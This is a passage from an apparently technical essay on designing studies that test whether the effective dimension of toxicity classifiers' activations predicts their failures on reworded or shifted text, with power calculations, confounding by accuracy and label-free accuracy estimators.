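A direct test would take many content classifiers and measure the effective dimension of one layer in each on ordinary text, along with each classifier's failure rate on reworded or shifted text. The choice of classifiers matters as much as the measurements. If most of them come from the same pretrained model, or if the high-dimensional ones are also the most accurate, a strong correlation may not help a developer.

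### Assembling the classifiers

All the classifiers should apply the same policy and score the same texts. They should differ in random seed, training settings, training data and *base model*, the pretrained language model that each one starts from. A tester could vary the training settings over the grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths that Chou and colleagues used for images. The training data could differ in size, and in whether the labels name the category of each violation or only mark a text as harmful.

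Language researchers have built similar sets. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely on pairs designed to mislead them. For example, "The baker thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the baker" share every word, but the second does not follow from the first. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reused these copies and added 100 smaller BERT models, one for every combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. It used both sets to test whether measures of similarity between networks' activations were related to accuracy on difficult pairs. The same procedure could be used to test PR.

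Ready-made collections exist for toxicity. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses Civil Comments, a collection of comments on online articles, as the ordinary text and AdvCivil, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate as shifted text. These come from the BOSS benchmark. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BOSS's creators looked for shifted collections on which a baseline model did much worse. Failure rates on these collections therefore probably overstate what a typical new platform would cause, but they can still show which classifiers fail more. AdvCivil is an adversarial version of Civil Comments, so its results belong with those for deliberate attacks.

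Before computing anything, the tester should write down one main measure and one main outcome. The measure could be within-class PR at the layer that feeds the head, corrected for sample size and computed from ordinary text only. The outcome could be the share of correctly flagged harmful texts for which at least one of five checked rewordings changes the verdict. New platforms, new classes and attacks each need a separate outcome, because Leavitt and Morcos found that dimension can be associated with better robustness to one kind of change and worse robustness to another.

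The tester should also set aside whole families of base models until the analysis is complete. A rule fitted to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers is more convincing if it predicts failures in ELECTRA classifiers than if it predicts them in another BERT classifier.

### How many classifiers are enough

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a correlation that really exists. For a true correlation $r$, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent classifiers needed is approximately

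$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2.$$

The table also gives, for each correlation $r$, the probability that a developer who chooses between two random classifiers by dimension alone picks the better one. If dimension and failure rate follow a joint normal distribution, this probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r$.

| Strength of correlation | Classifiers needed | Right choice between two |
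|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 47 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 60% |
| 0.14 | about 400 | 54% |

Detecting a correlation is easier than measuring it. If 29 classifiers give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73.

Noise in either measurement weakens the observed correlation. If noise makes up 20% of the variance between classifiers in both PR and failure rate, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.4, and the study needs 47 classifiers instead of 29. Robustness can be especially noisy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified robustness, which counts only the inputs for which a proof rules out any successful small perturbation. For comparison, it cites 0.1% for the ordinary accuracy of an ImageNet network across 50 seeds. The correlation between robustness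 on two test sets was 0.963 in one case and only 0.455 in another. A tester can check for this problem by splitting the shifted texts in half and comparing the classifiers' failure rates on the two halves.

### Why a hundred seeds are not a hundred classifiers

Training 100 classifiers from one base model is easier than finding 100 base models, but the classifiers will be more alike. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared pairs of BERT models fine-tuned for the same tasks. On ordinary test data, models from the same pretraining run agreed on 1–2% more examples than models from different runs. On misleading sentence pairs, models from the same run agreed 88% of the time, compared with 82% for models from different runs.

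The resemblance can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a study trains $m$ classifiers from each base model, $n$ in total. Let $\rho_d$ and $\rho_f$ be the shares of the variance in dimension and in failure rate that come from the base model. For a test of whether the two are correlated at all, the classifiers count as roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_d\rho_f}$$

independent ones. If both shares are one half, 100 classifiers from five base models count as about 17, whereas 90 classifiers from 30 base models count as 60. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole base models with all their classifiers.

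Extra seeds are still useful because averaging over them reduces noise. They also let the tester compute the correlation within each base model, which a developer needs when choosing among training runs of that model. A developer choosing among base models needs the correlation between them instead. The two correlations can have opposite signs. In Yadav's small image networks, higher PR went with higher accuracy across designs but with lower accuracy between two versions of the same design.

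### Sixty chances to find a correlation

A BERT classifier has 12 layers, and a tester could compute PR, effective rank, a threshold count, TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimate in each, which gives 60 correlations with the failure rate. If dimension has no relation to failure, about three of them will pass a 5% test by chance. If the 60 tests were independent, the probability that at least one passes would be 95%. Neighboring layers give similar values, so the real probability is lower, but the best of 60 correlations is still weak evidence that dimension predicts failure.

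The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to 0.083%. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power then takes about 61 independent classifiers instead of 29. Choosing one layer and one measure in advance keeps the number at 29. The tester can still explore the other 59 combinations, as long as they then test whether any promising one also predicts failures in the base models set aside at the start.

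### When accuracy explains the correlation

In a hypothetical set of many classifiers, dimension correlates with the failure rate on reworded text at −0.50, so classifiers with a higher dimension tend to fail less. Dimension also correlates with ordinary accuracy at 0.60, and accuracy correlates with the failure rate at −0.70.

If dimension were related to failure only through accuracy, we would expect a correlation of 0.60 × −0.70 = −0.42 between them. Most of the −0.50 is therefore unsurprising. The *partial correlation* measures what is left. To compute it, the tester predicts both dimension and failure from accuracy with linear regression, then correlates the prediction errors. With $d$ for dimension, $f$ for failure and $a$ for accuracy, the formula is

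$$r_{df\cdot a} = \frac{r_{df} - r_{da}r_{fa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{da}^2)(1-r_{fa}^2)}} = \frac{-0.50 + 0.42}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.51}} \approx -0.14.$$

Accuracy alone explains 49% of the variance in failure rates, and adding dimension raises this to 50%. Using dimension to choose between two equally accurate classifiers would identify the more robust one about 54% of the time. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between dimension and failure rate is −0.14, and confirming that it is not zero would take about 400 independent classifiers.

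The adjustment is incomplete if the tester measures accuracy imprecisely. Suppose the correlation between dimension and failure is exactly −0.42, so that true accuracy explains all of it. If 40% of the variance in measured accuracy is noise from a small test set, the partial correlation is −0.23 instead of zero. A careless researcher could report this as an independent effect of dimension.

Adjusting for accuracy can also hide a real effect. If higher dimension makes a classifier more accurate and greater accuracy makes it more robust, the partial correlation may be zero even though raising the dimension would improve robustness. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to predict failure, since accuracy is already available.

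### Predictors that need no shifted text

Dimension may add little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts about accuracy on shifted data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families to answer questions and to judge sentence pairs. In a plot of accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data, models from all the families fell on the same line. If toxicity classifiers behave the same way, their ordinary accuracy will predict their shifted accuracy almost perfectly, and dimension cannot add much. The 100 copies of BERT show that this does not hold for every shift. A study of dimension should include shifts under which classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy differ in shifted accuracy, because only then could dimension explain something that ordinary accuracy does not.

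The scores on ordinary text also provide two other predictors, margin and calibration. Margin can be measured, for instance, by the share of texts whose score is close to the threshold. Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier that is 90% confident on average but only 75% accurate is poorly calibrated.

The hardest predictor for dimension to beat is a direct measurement of how often a classifier's label flips on a small set of checked rewordings. Suppose flip rates average 10% and vary between classifiers with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An estimate from 200 original texts has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it would correlate with the true flip rate at about 0.88 and pick the more robust of two classifiers 84% of the time. Even 50 texts would give a correlation of 0.69. Dimension would have to correlate with failure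 more strongly than that to replace an afternoon of checking rewordings. It is more likely to be useful for predicting failure on changes that nobody can sample yet, such as next year's slang.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabeled text

Once a classifier is running on a new platform, its operator has plenty of shifted text but no labels for it. Several methods estimate accuracy from this unlabeled text, so they are alternatives to effective dimension for monitoring the classifier.

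*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares methods based on confidence, the probability a classifier gives to its chosen label. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on ordinary comments, with an average confidence of 0.92, and its average confidence falls to 0.87 on a new platform.

- **Average confidence** takes the new average as the estimate, which gives 87%.
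- **Difference of confidence** subtracts the 5-point fall from the ordinary accuracy, which gives 85%.
- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)**, which Garg and colleagues introduced, first finds the confidence below which 10% of ordinary comments fall, matching the 10% error rate. If this cutoff is 0.7 and 18% of comments on the new platform fall below it, the estimate is 82%.

Other methods compare classifiers. The simplest trains two classifiers on the same data with different seeds and uses their disagreement rate on the new text as an estimate of the error rate. This fails when both make the same mistakes. If neither recognizes "mupp3t" as an insult, they agree, and the method counts both as correct.

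*Agreement-on-the-line* needs at least three classifiers but doesn't require their mistakes to be independent. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy on shifted data is a linear function of accuracy on ordinary data, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. The line appears after applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to each rate:

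$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary}) + b.$$

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the tester can fit $a$ and $b$ to the pairs and use them to convert each classifier's ordinary accuracy. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, an ordinary accuracy of 90% becomes 81%.

The table gives the average errors of these methods on text. Garg and colleagues tested toxicity labels on Civil Comments and ratings of Amazon reviews. Their errors are in percentage points, measured after they calibrated the confidences on ordinary text. The agreement-on-the-line study of language models tested sentence pairs from two shifted collections, SNLI and a part of MNLI with different sources. Its errors are percentages of the true accuracy.

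| Method | Civil Comments | Amazon reviews | SNLI | MNLI, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 7.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| Average confidence | 11.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Difference of confidence | 11.0 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| Direct agreement between models | 16.7 | 17.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | not tested | not tested | 2.1 | 0.4 |

ATC was the best method for toxicity, but an error of 7 points is too large to distinguish a 90% accurate classifier from an 85% accurate one, unless both estimates are wrong by a similar amount. ATC was also the worst method on the other part of MNLI, where accuracy hardly changed.

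Agreement-on-the-line looks better, but none of these studies tested it on toxicity, and its accuracy depends on how the classifiers differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that fine-tuned copies of one base model must start from different random heads. Copies that differed only in the order of their training data, or in which part of it they received, agreed too often on shifted text. Even with random heads, a version of the method had an error of 11.7% on SNLI with copies of one base model and 2.9% with a mixture of base models. The set of classifiers needed to study dimension would suit this method well.

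The tester can also check the method by seeing whether the agreement rates fall on a line. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every shift.

### Why no predictor works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that labeled ordinary data and unlabeled shifted data cannot determine accuracy on the shifted data without an assumption about the kind of shift. Suppose 10% of the comments on a forum are harmful. A classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the allowed ones, so it flags 12.5% of all comments and misclassifies 6.5%. On a new platform, it flags 42.5% of comments.

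One explanation is that harmful comments are more common on the new platform, while the classifier still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. Half of the comments must then be harmful, and the error rate is 12.5%. Another is that the new platform has more of the kind of comment the classifier flags, while a flagged comment has a 64% chance of being harmful, as on the forum. The error rate is then 16.6%. The share of flagged comments is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labels.

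Dimension computed from ordinary text contains even less information about the shift. Any rule that predicts failure from this dimension depends on the assumption that future shifts resemble those in the study, so success on one shifted collection would not justify using the rule on another.

Confidence can fail to reveal errors caused by rewording. If a classifier confidently labels a threat harmful but confidently labels a polite paraphrase of it safe, its confidence stays above ATC's cutoff, and ATC counts the second label as correct. Sahoo and colleagues' probes made many such confident errors when the activations they read changed.

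### Ranking classifiers and flagging texts

PR describes a classifier over a whole collection of texts, so an operator cannot use it to find which of today's comments the classifier has misjudged. That requires a value for each text, such as its margin or the distance of its activations from familiar ones. Comparing classifiers and flagging individual texts are separate tasks, and a measure that succeeds at one may fail at the other. For example, it could rank 30 classifiers perfectly by failure rate without identifying which texts any of them misjudged.

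An average over all texts can also hide where a classifier fails. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a BERT toxicity classifier whose accuracy was only 1.3% lower on Civil Comments that mention women than on the rest. A statistical test on its 768-dimensional activations found evidence that the change in the mix of comments lowered accuracy by more than 5% in a subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments.

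An operator could recompute PR every week on live traffic and investigate when it changes. But pooled PR also changes with the share of harmful texts, even when the classifier works as well as before. Within-class PR avoids this problem but requires labels, and an operator with fresh labels can measure the error rate directly.

Errors measured on earlier shifts can at least show how far to trust a monitor. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) used a BERT-based classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments at different online publications. It measured how far these estimates usually missed at publications with human labels, then used those errors to widen the interval for a new publication. The adjusted intervals came closer to their intended reliability. A forecast based on dimension would need the same adjustment, using its errors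 on several past platforms.

### Changing dimension while holding the scores fixed

If dimension reliably ranked unfamiliar classifiers by robustness, a developer could use it to choose among them without knowing why it worked or whether it caused the robustness. But training classifiers to have a higher dimension might not make them more robust, because the correlation might come from something else that the training leaves unchanged. Testing this requires changing the dimension and measuring the effect on robustness.

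Yadav tried to raise and lower dimension after training, both by adding noise and by projecting the activations of image networks onto their leading principal directions. In ResNet18, keeping 16 of 512 directions lowered PR from 9.8 to 8.8 and accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. He counts this as evidence for a causal link, but it does not show that dimension affects accuracy, because accuracy barely changed. He also did not test the projected networks on shifted images, where the removed directions might matter.

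A better approach is to change a chosen property of the activations during training, then measure both that property and the failure. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) did this with a property other than dimension, training toxicity classifiers on comments from two sources. In one, a comment was toxic exactly when it mentioned women, and in the other, toxicity and mentions of women were independent. An extra term in the training loss penalized dependence between the features for these two attributes. With this term, accuracy dropped less when the link between the attributes disappeared, and the drop correlated strongly with the remaining dependence between the features.

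For dimension, a tester could start with one trained classifier, the teacher, and train new classifiers to reproduce its logits on ordinary text. An added term pushes within-class PR towards a target $t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i - z_i^{\text{teacher}}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\ln \mathrm{PR}_{\text{within}} - \ln t\right)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for text $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. Three groups of classifiers could have targets of 10, 30 and 90. If all of them reproduce the teacher's logits closely on fresh ordinary text, they have nearly the same accuracy, margins and calibration on that text. Any consistent difference in flip rates must then come from how their scores respond to rewording.

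The training has to estimate PR from far more texts than a usual batch contains. The naive PR of 32 texts from one class cannot exceed 31, so a target of 90 would be unreachable.

The network could also satisfy the added term by only rescaling the layer's directions and adjusting the head's weights to match, which leaves every verdict the same. To detect this, the tester can use linear regression to predict one group's activations from another's, and vice versa, on ordinary and reworded text. If all the predictions are nearly perfect, the training has only rescaled the layer. Otherwise, the experiment can show whether this way of raising PR also makes the scores less sensitive to wording.

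Runs with different seeds can serve as replicates here because the tester decides which target each run receives. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups takes about 16 runs per group. The result would apply only to the base model tested, so the tester should repeat the experiment with several others. Another group should receive an equally strong penalty on a different property of the activations, such as total variance, to test whether the effect is specific to dimension.

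### What would justify using dimension

For model selection, the most relevant test uses pairs of classifiers built from the base models set aside at the start, with the ordinary accuracies in each pair differing by at most half a percentage point. The tester predicts which classifier in each pair will have the lower flip rate, first from margin and calibration, then with dimension added. An improvement from 60% to 70% correct would be useful if it appears in most families and its interval excludes zero. If the developer can obtain a small paraphrase set, adding dimension should also improve predictions that already use results from that set.

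Success only with new classes would justify a narrower use, which is choosing a base model for future probes.

To be useful for monitoring, dimension would have to change before rises in the error rate that human reviewers later confirmed. It would have to do so in several past shifts, with few false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three unnecessary investigations a year. Dimension would also have to give earlier or more reliable warnings than ATC or agreement between classifiers, which use the same unlabeled text.

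A null result would also be informative, within limits. If dimension and robustness showed a correlation of zero across 30 independent classifiers, the 95% interval would run from −0.36 to 0.36. A weak relation would still be possible, but even at the ends of that interval, using dimension to pick the more robust of two classifiers would be right only about 62% of the time.
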